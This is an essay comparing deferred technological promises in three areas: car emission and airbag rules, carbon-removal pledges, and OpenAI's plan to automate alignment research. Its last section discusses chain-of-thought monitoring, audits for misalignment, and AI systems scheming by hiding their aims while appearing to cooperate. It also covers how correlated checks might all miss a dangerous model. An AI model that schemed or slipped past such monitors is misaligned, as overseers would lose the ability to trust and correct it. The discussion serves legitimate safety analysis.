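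A new technical objection also arose when EPA hearings found that catalysts produced sulfuric acid, according to a White House fact sheet in the Ford Library (1975). President Gerald Ford proposed keeping the existing limits through the 1981 model year. He argued in a statement, also in the Ford Library, that the easiest part of the cleanup was over and that further progress would be slower and cost more.

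In 1977, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits until 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981, according to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, an EPA chronology. That was five or six years after the original deadlines. But even the interim limits for 1975 had required cars to emit about 83% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than cars without controls.

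Patents offer some evidence that the law also changed what companies invented. Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 successful US patent applications for emission controls between 1968 and 1998. Patenting rose in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, and fell in the 1980s, when they mostly were not. But this timing is weak evidence of a link, and the study's direct measure of regulatory pressure, the cost of compliance, had no significant effect on emission patents. Patenting in car safety followed a similar pattern.

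### Airbags from 1969 to 1991

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for American cars. In 1967, federal rules required seat belts in every new car, but most people didn't wear them. Two years later, the government proposed passive restraints, which protect people without requiring them to do anything. At first this meant airbags, but regulators later also accepted automatic belts, which attach to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes.

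| Year | Who acted | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Nixon administration | Passive restraints for front seats due by July 1973 |
| 1972 | Nixon administration | New date of August 1975 |
| 1975 | Ford administration | New date of August 1976 |
| 1976 | Ford administration | Indefinite suspension, with a trial of up to 500,000 cars proposed |
| 1977 | Carter administration | No trial; passive restraints due in all new cars by the 1984 model year |
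| 1981 | Reagan administration | Withdrawal |
| 1984 | Reagan administration | Phase-in by September 1989, unless enough states passed seat-belt laws |
| 1991 | Congress | Airbags due in all new cars from September 1997 |

The 1972 version let carmakers use an ignition interlock in the meantime. The interlock stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most companies chose it for their 1974 models, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned regulators from requiring it. In 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected similar resistance from the public.

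GM had meanwhile tried to sell airbags. It put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for testing in the 1973 model year and then offered them as an option on some larger cars. It ordered sensors for 100,000 cars from the supplier Eaton but sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. After that, GM joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

The Carter administration expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and the rest to have automatic belts. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a type that owners could easily unhook and leave unhooked. NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued over the withdrawal.

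The Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* Justice White (1983) explained that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on that point. The Court also remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost. The decision required NHTSA to reconsider and give better reasons, but it did not require airbags.

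In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole offered a compromise. Carmakers would phase in passive restraints by September 1989, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers therefore campaigned for seat-belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the federal criteria, so the requirement remained.

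Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. The 1991 statute ended the option of using automatic belts alone. By then, several companies were already installing airbags, and Congress was mostly requiring the whole industry to do the same.

### What made the difference

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the different outcomes to politics and the regulatory process, not to cost or technical complexity. The EPA could postpone the 1975 emission limits by only one year, and companies needed an Act of Congress for any further delay. NHTSA could rewrite its own airbag rule, so a company that disliked the date could lobby the agency or wait for the next election.

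This can't be the whole explanation, because Congress postponed the emission limits too. Carmakers' obligations during each delay probably mattered as much. They still had to meet interim limits well below those for 1974 when the emission deadlines were postponed, but they could usually keep installing the same seat belts when the airbag deadlines were.

Suppliers also had better reasons to invest in catalysts than in airbags. Because the emission limits covered every car, suppliers could expect a market of about ten million units a year, and specialty companies such as Engelhard and Corning entered it. Eaton, by contrast, depended on GM selling airbags to buyers who could decline them. A company that disagreed with the rest of the industry over emissions could also show regulators that its competitors could meet the limits, while GM's early airbags mostly gave the industry evidence that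 customers weren't interested.

Lee and colleagues disagree with Gerard and Lave about the technology, arguing that introducing a device does not show that it is ready, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. GM and Ford abandoned their early airbags partly because of concerns about people sitting out of position. But Coleman had judged the technology feasible, and NHTSA still called it sound when withdrawing the rule in 1981.

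The airbag case therefore counts against the idea that vague promises cause delay. The requirement named the companies, set a date and included a crash test that a car could fail, but lobbying, public irritation and changes of government were enough to delay it. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented from part of the 1983 decision, wrote that NHTSA's change of view "seems to be related to the election of a new President" from a different party. He considered this a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering a rule.

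In 1981, NHTSA withdrew its rule requiring automatic protection in cars. At the same time, it made a vague promise to work with carmakers to make such protection available, and to consider regulation if that failed. Because the promise came with the withdrawal, it looks more like an excuse for the delay than the cause of it.

The courts may have contributed to NHTSA's caution. Mashaw and Harfst argue that defeats in court drove the agency away from making new rules and toward recalling defective cars. In Senate testimony, Coglianese disputes this and considers budgets and declining public support for safety regulation more plausible explanations.

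Repeated rewriting of a rule can also discourage investment, because a company that expects the next government to withdraw a requirement has a good reason not to spend money on it yet. Carmakers spent several years preparing for the Carter administration's rule, which was due to take effect in September 1982 after a one-year delay. In October 1982, while the rule's withdrawal was in dispute, NHTSA told the appeals court that carmakers could not comply before September 1985. Even if the courts had restored the rule immediately, the reversal would have delayed compliance by three years.

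Another advantage of the emission limits was that they covered something measurable. Carmakers and EPA argued about whether a car could pass, but they agreed that the goal was to reduce specific pollutants and that instruments could measure them. Congress could therefore set a limit before anyone knew how to meet it. AI regulators have no comparable instrument for measuring alignment.

### What the airbag delay cost and what people learned

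In 1977, NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1980, its estimate was 9,000 a year once every car had them. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved 2,396 people aged 13 and over in 2014 (*Lives Saved in 2014 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws*, 2015). The figures are not directly comparable, because the early forecasts also covered automatic belts and assumed that most people would otherwise be unbelted.

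These figures allow a rough estimate of how many lives were lost because of the 1981 withdrawal. Once every car on the road has a device, it saves about as many lives in a year as it will save in one model year's cars over their lifetimes. The withdrawal delayed passive restraints by about six model years. That is 54,000 lives at 9,000 per model year, or about 14,000 at the 2014 figure for airbags.

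Even the lower number may be too high, because the withdrawn rule would mostly have produced detachable automatic belts. If everyone had unhooked them, the delay would have made almost no difference, but the limited evidence suggests that many people would have left them attached. In 1980 Chevettes, 70% of people with automatic belts used them, compared with 31% with ordinary belts. Those cars had no ignition interlock to force people to wear the belts, though their buyers may have cared unusually strongly about safety.

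The delay also gave carmakers more reason to support state seat-belt laws than an immediate airbag requirement would have. Campaigns for those laws helped raise seat-belt use from about one in seven people in the early 1980s to almost nine in ten by 2014. Seat belts saved an estimated 12,802 lives that year, more than five times as many as airbags. Some of the laws would probably have passed without the 1984 compromise.

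The best argument for having waited is that early airbags killed some occupants. Between 1990 and 2008, frontal airbags killed roughly 290 people in low-speed crashes, mostly in vehicles built before 1998. Many were children, including babies in rear-facing seats, and some were small adults who sat close to the steering wheel. Requiring airbags nationwide in the 1970s might have led to more deaths, since fewer people wore belts then and children more often rode in front.

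The test was partly at fault. The 1970 rule used a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. An airbag has to inflate very quickly to stop an unbelted man of that size, and the force of that can kill a child. A carmaker could therefore pass the test with an airbag that was dangerous to people the test left out. Regulators allowed less powerful airbags in 1997 and later added tests with dummies representing children and small women.

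But waiting did not reveal the danger in time. GM and Ford knew in the 1970s about the risk to people sitting out of position, and airbags still killed children in the 1990s. Regulators changed the test only after airbags were in millions of cars. Coleman's trial of up to 500,000 cars might have exposed the problem much earlier and on a smaller scale. His successor, Brock Adams, canceled it because he wanted to require passive restraints in every car without more delay.

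## Carbon removal: promises of later clean-up and emission cuts now

Climate researchers have directly tested whether hearing that a solution is coming leads people to do less in the meantime, which was the hardest step to observe in the earlier cases. The solution here is carbon dioxide removal, which takes the gas out of the air and stores it. Methods range from planting trees to running machines that filter the air.

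Governments could remove carbon in addition to cutting emissions, or they could count on removal and cut less. Researchers use the term mitigation deterrence ("mitigation" usually means cutting emissions) when the prospect of removal leads to smaller or later cuts. Many also call this moral hazard, by analogy with homeowners who take less care to prevent fires once they are insured.

### A carbon budget with and without removal

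Warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, so scientists can estimate a carbon budget for a given temperature limit. In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters (2016) put the budget for a likely chance of staying below 2°C at 600 to 1,200 billion metric tons, counted from 2016 until temperatures peak. The world was emitting about 40 billion tons a year in 2016.

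Suppose the budget for the rest of the century is 800 billion tons, and emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tons a year to zero. The table compares a plan without removal with one that counts on removing 400 billion tons later.

| | No removal | 400 billion tons removed later |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions allowed | 800 billion tons | 1,200 billion tons |
| Time to reach zero | 40 years | 60 years |
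| Cut needed each year | 1 billion tons | 0.67 billion tons |
| Emissions in year 20 | 20 billion tons | 27 billion tons |

If everyone learns in year 20 that removal won't work, the world on the slower path has already emitted 667 billion tons. It then has ten years to reach zero emissions, so it must cut them four times as fast as before. If they learn after year 25, the budget has run out. Even if removal works, temperatures may exceed the limit for decades before they come back down, which climate scientists call overshoot.

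Governments get most of their long-range scenarios from integrated assessment models, computer models of the economy, energy use and climate that calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios for staying below 2°C. In many of them, the amount of carbon removed was about as large as the remaining budget. Removal on that scale would extend the time to reach zero in the example above to 80 years.

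The models rely on removal because they give less weight to future costs and often assume perfect knowledge of future technology. At a discount rate of 5%, spending $200 to remove a ton in 50 years counts as spending about $17 today, so a model that minimizes cost will use later removal in place of any present cut that costs more than that per ton.

Most of the removal in these scenarios came from BECCS, which involves burning plants for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The plants take carbon from the air as they grow. Growing them typically required land one to two times the area of India. Many scenarios assumed large-scale use of BECCS as early as 2030, but in 2016 there was only one large demonstration facility.

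Anderson and Peters called reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor communities with low emissions would suffer most if removal failed. They supported researching it and possibly using it, but wanted governments to plan emission cuts on the assumption that it would not work at scale.

Lackner and colleagues objected in a letter included in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They saw no evidence that faith in removal had delayed emission cuts, and thought free-riding between countries could easily explain the delay. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even though it might not save them.

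Anderson and Peters replied that 2°C scenarios without carbon removal, apart from tree planting, involve burning considerably less fossil fuel than scenarios with it. As the example shows, this follows almost from arithmetic, and it is evidence about models more than about governments, which were not following either kind of scenario. Governments' pledges for the 2015 Paris Agreement added up to rising emissions until at least 2030, so something else must also have been holding back cuts. The scenarios with removal may still have done harm by making weak pledges look compatible with a 2°C limit, which would have reduced the pressure to strengthen them.

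### Five targets and the technologies that came with them

Other technologies made climate targets look affordable before BECCS did. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each phase, policymakers and researchers expressed the goal differently and expected different technologies to help meet it.

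| Climate summit | Main way of expressing the goal | Prominent technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilize greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture at power plants, with BECCS appearing in models |
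| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | BECCS and other kinds of removal |

The technologies fell short of what was promised. Britain completed only one more nuclear plant after announcing a revival, and carbon capture got little further than research facilities in its early years. McLaren and Markusson argue that each technology started as an optional way to make the target cheaper and became indispensable as other action fell behind. By the time of the carbon budgets, emissions had risen so far that modelers could hardly meet the targets without assuming later removal. This didn't require dishonesty, and McLaren and Markusson accept that scientists may have made the promises in good faith.

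Their most concrete example is the "capture-ready" power plant. Carbon capture was expected to cut a fossil-fuel plant's emissions by up to 90%, and the idea that owners could add it later made it easier to keep building such plants. American reactors were similarly licensed on the expectation of a waste repository. In both cases, the promise of a later solution helped specific projects get approved that would produce more emissions or waste.

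The history is weaker evidence that the promises caused delay. Most of its national examples are British, and the targets also changed form because computer models improved. High costs, public opposition and the financial crisis all held back carbon capture. A government unwilling to impose costly cuts would also have welcomed any technology that gave it an excuse, so the promises could as easily have been a result of that unwillingness as a cause of delay. McLaren and Markusson think the promises and the unwillingness influenced each other.

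### What people do after reading about a fix

In the volunteer's dilemma, players who believe in an outside rescue do less themselves. To test whether people behave this way in practice, researchers usually have one group read a short text about a climate technology and compare them with people who did not read it. Many of the experiments concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove carbon, but it raises the same worry that people will do less to cut emissions if they expect a technology to help later.

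Some studies support the worry. In 2017, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults, some of whom read about carbon removal. Those who read about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), about machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, or about removal in general tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for emission cuts. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. In some cases, the texts also raised support in other ways, which offset part of the effect. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening.

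The University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) summarizes two later experiments by the same team. The effects were very small or absent, even when the researchers added information about heat waves, flooding and other dangers. Hart, one of the researchers, concluded that people who communicate with the public need not worry much about discussing removal.

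An experiment in Germany suggested the opposite. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 people €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about solar geoengineering bought 4.6.

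That difference was not statistically significant. After Merk and colleagues adjusted for education, the feeling of a moral duty to act and other factors, it was about 0.8 offsets and statistically significant. But they asked about some of these attitudes after people had read the text, which might have changed the answers, so the adjusted figure is less reliable than it looks. People who thought solar geoengineering would be effective had the best reason to relax, but they did not buy fewer offsets than the comparison group, which is more useful evidence about the waiting hypothesis.

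Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, also found the opposite of deterrence. Americans who received information about solar geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax. They may have been alarmed to learn that scientists were seriously considering spraying particles into the sky, and concluded that climate change was worse than they had thought.

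In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a more careful test on 2,284 Americans. The researchers committed to their analysis in advance and hid the purpose of the study by mixing the climate text with texts about abortion and gene editing. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study. Of those who had read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who had read nothing about climate. Support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.71 in the first group and 3.80 in the second. Neither difference was significant.

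Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than five percentage points in the share of people who donated to the climate charity. Since only about 15% donated, the share could still have fallen by almost a third. Their data are good evidence against a large effect but can't exclude a moderate one.

The biggest experiments used Facebook advertisements. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), showed about 340,000 users advertisements for a large American environmental group. Some mentioned carbon removal or solar geoengineering, and others only ordinary climate action. In one comparison across a broad audience, 1.61% of users "liked" the group's page after an advertisement that presented solar geoengineering as part of a rational climate policy, compared with 1.76% after one about clean technology.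 Balanced messages generally made little or no difference. However, liking a page takes very little effort, and people can like an environmental group without supporting any particular policy.

Presentation seems to matter more when it is extreme. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a 2019 study in which Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emission cuts, most clearly when the description was highly optimistic. Highly optimistic descriptions are the closest to a vague promise, but most of the other experiments deliberately avoided them by mentioning risks as well as benefits.

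Published findings on removal are divided, as Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) say, but the larger and more careful experiments mostly find small effects or none, so the evidence leans against a large effect from a short, balanced text. In *Perceptions and communication*, Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 recent papers and called the evidence on moral hazard "mixed", but they were asking whether worry about moral hazard turns people against removal. They also found that most newspaper articles about removal emphasize the need to cut emissions, so the balanced texts in the experiments are probably similar to what the public usually reads.

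### Governments and companies

An average voter's reaction matters less if governments and companies decide how much to cut. Merk and colleagues caution that policymakers and interest groups might react differently from the people in their experiment. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine in *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company that earns money from every year of delay has a much stronger reason to repeat an optimistic promise than someone with €10 to spend on offsets.

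The evidence about such organizations is thinner. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the dispute and found that researchers commonly recognize deterrence in modeled scenarios but disagree about it in the real world, partly because some study individuals and others study institutions. *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce, 2023) notes that much of the literature remains theoretical. A direct test would compare governments that had heard about removal with similar ones that had not, but all governments have now heard about it.

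Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that Andrews and colleagues (2022) ran an experimental game in which players acted as citizens or policymakers facing a climate disaster. The citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. The game offers only a small clue about real policymakers, but a government that made the same mistake might hold back useful research for fear of how the public would react.

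The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *The CDR gap* (2026) compares the carbon removal governments have pledged with the amount in the most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100. For 2030, governments have pledged 2.5 billion tons a year, 0.3 billion less than in the scenarios. For 2050, they have pledged 3.6 billion tons a year, which is 5.2 billion less. The plans they submitted in 2025 hardly changed this.

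So more than half of the 2050 removal in those scenarios has no government backing. Lackner and colleagues had hoped that removal would suffer less from free-riding than emission cuts, because it requires money but no change in people's behavior. But countries can free-ride on payments too, and at an assumed $100 a ton, closing the 2050 gap would cost $520 billion a year. The shortfall does not prove that governments have cut emissions less because they expect removal, since they may be doing too little of both for the same reasons.

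### Separate targets for cuts and removal

Critics of the promises often agree that the world needs carbon removal. Markusson and McLaren, who wrote the history of the five targets, see little or no hope of avoiding harmful climate change without both rapid emission cuts and a lot of removal. Removal would have to balance the emissions that can't be avoided. Resilience's *The current state of ‘carbon dioxide removal’ around the world* (2026) adds that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, after which only large-scale removal could bring it back down. Refusing to discuss removal in order to keep people focused on cuts would therefore have its own drawback.

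*Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments mandate emission cuts and near-term removal separately, so that a promise of one cannot replace the other. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons a year and aims for net zero, meaning that it removes as much as it still emits. Under a single net-zero target, it could plan to cut 60 million tons and remove 40 million. If it then managed to remove only 10 million, it would still be adding 30 million tons a year to the atmosphere. With separate targets of cutting 90 million tons and removing 10 million, the same amount of removal would bring it to net zero.

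Separate numbers for cuts and removal would also make the common call to "do both" somewhat more specific. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) criticizes the habit of saying that the world needs both without explaining what that means or how to achieve it. The article recommends making clear that removal can play only a minor role compared with cuts.

Separate targets cannot stop every kind of substitution. A government that expects plenty of removal can set a weak target for cuts, say 75 million tons instead of 90 million, and then meet it. Separate targets could also make a country pay more than necessary for the same effect on the climate, if removing a ton becomes cheaper than the last and hardest cuts. The country could avoid some of that expense by relaxing its target for cuts only after the extra carbon dioxide was in storage.

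## OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's plan for alignment relies on automated alignment research. People would align one AI system about as capable as a human researcher, and that system would then work out how to align its more capable successors. Like climate plans that count on carbon removal, this leaves part of the job to a technology that barely exists yet. Automated alignment research might make the problem much easier later, which is also a reason to leave the hardest parts until then.

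### The pledge of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It admitted that it had no way to control an AI much smarter than people, because existing methods depend on human supervision. It formed a new team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host described the plan as building an AI that people can trust to research alignment as well as a person would, then handing it whatever remains unsolved.

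People had to do a good deal of research before they could trust such a system. They needed ways to use AI to help grade work they couldn't grade alone, and to search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods would catch them.

| | What OpenAI said | How easily anyone could check it |
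|---|---|---|
| Party | OpenAI, with a team led by Sutskever and Leike | Easily |
| Date | Four years, so July 2027 | Easily |
| Budget | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Hardly, without a schedule or a rule for what counts |
| Test of success | Evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community | Only roughly, because nobody was named as judge |

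This pledge is far more specific than the Paris declaration and doesn't fit the definition of a diffuse promise. OpenAI also said that it might fail. But the pledge included no penalty for missing the date, and nobody outside the company could inspect the budget.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. If the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, alignment work would get 20,000 chips from the start. If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%, the work would get 5,000. OpenAI could also have provided 1% a year for three years and 17% in the fourth, so the work would get only 1,000 chips in the first year. If the pledge allowed that schedule, nobody could have shown that OpenAI was behind until the final year.

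The 20% was also a fixed amount, based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of its total by 2026. OpenAI could therefore have kept the pledge in full and still given alignment a small share of its computing power.

### What happened to the computing power

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. One said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure.

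The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. It published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and the sources spoke anonymously. In the company's partial defense, work outside the Superalignment team might have counted toward the pledge, which dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute. Ordinary safety work on ChatGPT shouldn't count, because OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to it. But when Leike resigned, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled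 for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

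Product priorities and a fight inside the company explain this failure better than a waiting game does. The pledge named the people who would do the work, but other executives controlled the chips and would have had to give up something else to provide them. The chipmakers, by contrast, expected to make money by meeting the dates on their shared roadmap.

The reporting also doesn't show that anyone outside OpenAI did less alignment work because of the pledge. The pledge may even have increased that work at first, since OpenAI used the announcement to urge machine learning researchers to move into alignment. Promises similarly attracted people and money in the fields van Lente studied.

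After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to rely more on testing models under development and less on working out in theory how to make future ones safe.

### The automated researcher, now due in March 2028

OpenAI still planned to build an AI researcher after the team ended. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision on both alignment and the development of more capable models.

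That is eight months after the date by which OpenAI had hoped to solve alignment with such a tool, though the two projects aren't identical. The 2028 date applies only to the researcher. The September report includes no date for solving alignment and no commitment to set aside a share of computing power for it.

In November, OpenAI published a table of new measurements of how often its AI agents completed research tasks without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

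| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents.

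These rates cover AI research in general, and most of the tasks are much smaller than a research program. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced in the September data. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff still criticized the agents' research judgment. Staff said people came up with the ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

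The promise to automate research looks believable because OpenAI met its first target date and success rates roughly doubled or more than doubled in seven months. This progress doesn't show whether the same tools will solve alignment.

### The case for leaving much of the work until later

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's reasons in the September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki considers generalization the fundamental difficulty in alignment. A developer can train a model to behave well in a million situations and still not know how it will behave in a new one. Researchers have no satisfactory theory for predicting this, and Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

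Alignment researchers also need real systems to study. Modern reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can read these steps for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI calls this chain-of-thought monitoring, and it is the company's main way of checking how its models behave. Before reasoning models existed, researchers trying to develop it would have had almost nothing to monitor. Pachocki's other example of alignment advancing with capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early chatbots safer and more useful.

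There is now direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research. In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents develop ways to reduce ten known alignment failures. They measured how much of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect score each method closed. For deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. According to the paper, all 28 human participants had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the failure in question.

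Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes a more modest case for deferring the theory. It argues that fully understanding alignment could easily take many years, which competition may not allow, so developers should concentrate on catching misalignment in the first human-level systems. They would train a model, audit it in several independent ways (the "bumpers"), and go back and retrain it if they found warning signs. A model that passed could then help with the harder research.

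A calculation shows how strong the argument for waiting can be. Suppose alignment needs 200 years of work by one researcher, so a team of 25 could finish in eight years. Suppose also that in three years, AI tools will make the team ten times as fast. If the team does nothing until then, it will need about ten more months to finish, compared with six if it works throughout. Three years of work by 25 people would bring the solution forward by less than four months.

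### Why the remaining time matters

Those four months could still decide the outcome if a company has to align a dangerous system seven months after the tools arrive. In an essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues more generally that even if AI does nearly all the alignment research, it needs enough time to finish before developers build the next generation of systems. He still values automating the research because human researchers are too few and too slow.

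The calculation also changes if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a quarter of the work, or 50 researcher-years, is learning how to judge results, and people still have to do that at their old speed. AI makes the other 150 researcher-years of work go ten times as fast.

| What the team does during the first three years | Time it still needs once the tools arrive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 years |
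| Only work that AI will later speed up | 2.3 years |
| Work that AI won't speed up, then some of the rest | 6 months |

The numbers in this example are invented, and in practice nobody can finish learning to judge results before there are any. But the example suggests that a company that believes in automated research should first pay for the work AI won't speed up. Leaving everything until later makes sense only if AI will speed up everything, or if the company can stop and wait.

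One company may not be able to pause development for long. A developer with a six-month lead can spend those six months on safety without falling behind, but then it has to resume development or let a rival overtake it. The bumpers plan has the same weakness. Developers might discover that aligning a human-level system is slow and expensive, and then the plan works only if competitors and regulators give them enough time.

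Carlsmith is somewhat hopeful that rivals could give each other that time. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance that everyone dies is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence before its rival, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to, but if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points. It might therefore prefer to hold back too, even without the threat of a penalty. That makes the situation easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, unless one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

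Carlsmith also rejects the conclusion that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a slowdown. Extra time helps only if people use it to learn how to make AI systems safe, especially those that will do alignment research.

### Can people judge the results?

A developer relying on automated research eventually has to decide whether the next system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this decision could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

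According to Bowkis and colleagues, the research program has to estimate the overall probability that the next system is not scheming, or hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate. They point out that researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to combine indirect evidence without a clear standard for doing so, using human judgment that is systematically flawed. They could miss mistakes, and even if their findings are correct, they could become overconfident when they combine them.

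Suppose a developer uses six checks, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all six will miss it about once in 16,000 cases. But if the same kind of AI designed all six, they may share a blind spot. In the worst case, they all miss the same models, and the chance of missing a dangerous one is still 20%. The reports on the individual checks could be identical in both cases, so the developer would also need to know whether the checks tend to miss the same models.

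OpenAI's recent mathematics gives some idea of the checking that AI-produced research needs. On October 6, 2026, the company released a set of results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians have unusually good ways of finding such errors, including software that checks formal proofs line by line, but no comparable software exists for checking arguments about an AI system's motives.

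The Anthropic experiment answers only part of this objection. Its agents worked on failures that existing benchmarks and automated audits could measure, so the researchers could see which methods helped. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to the open-ended, hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that AI researchers begin with experiments that people can check, and use them to improve the methods for checking everything else, such as AI-assisted grading and ways to detect scheming. People would then have better tools for judging arguments that no experiment can settle. This is probably the best available answer, but nobody has shown that methods that catch known failures will also catch unknown ones. A developer could test this by planting subtle errors in alignment research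 and seeing whether AI-assisted reviewers find them.

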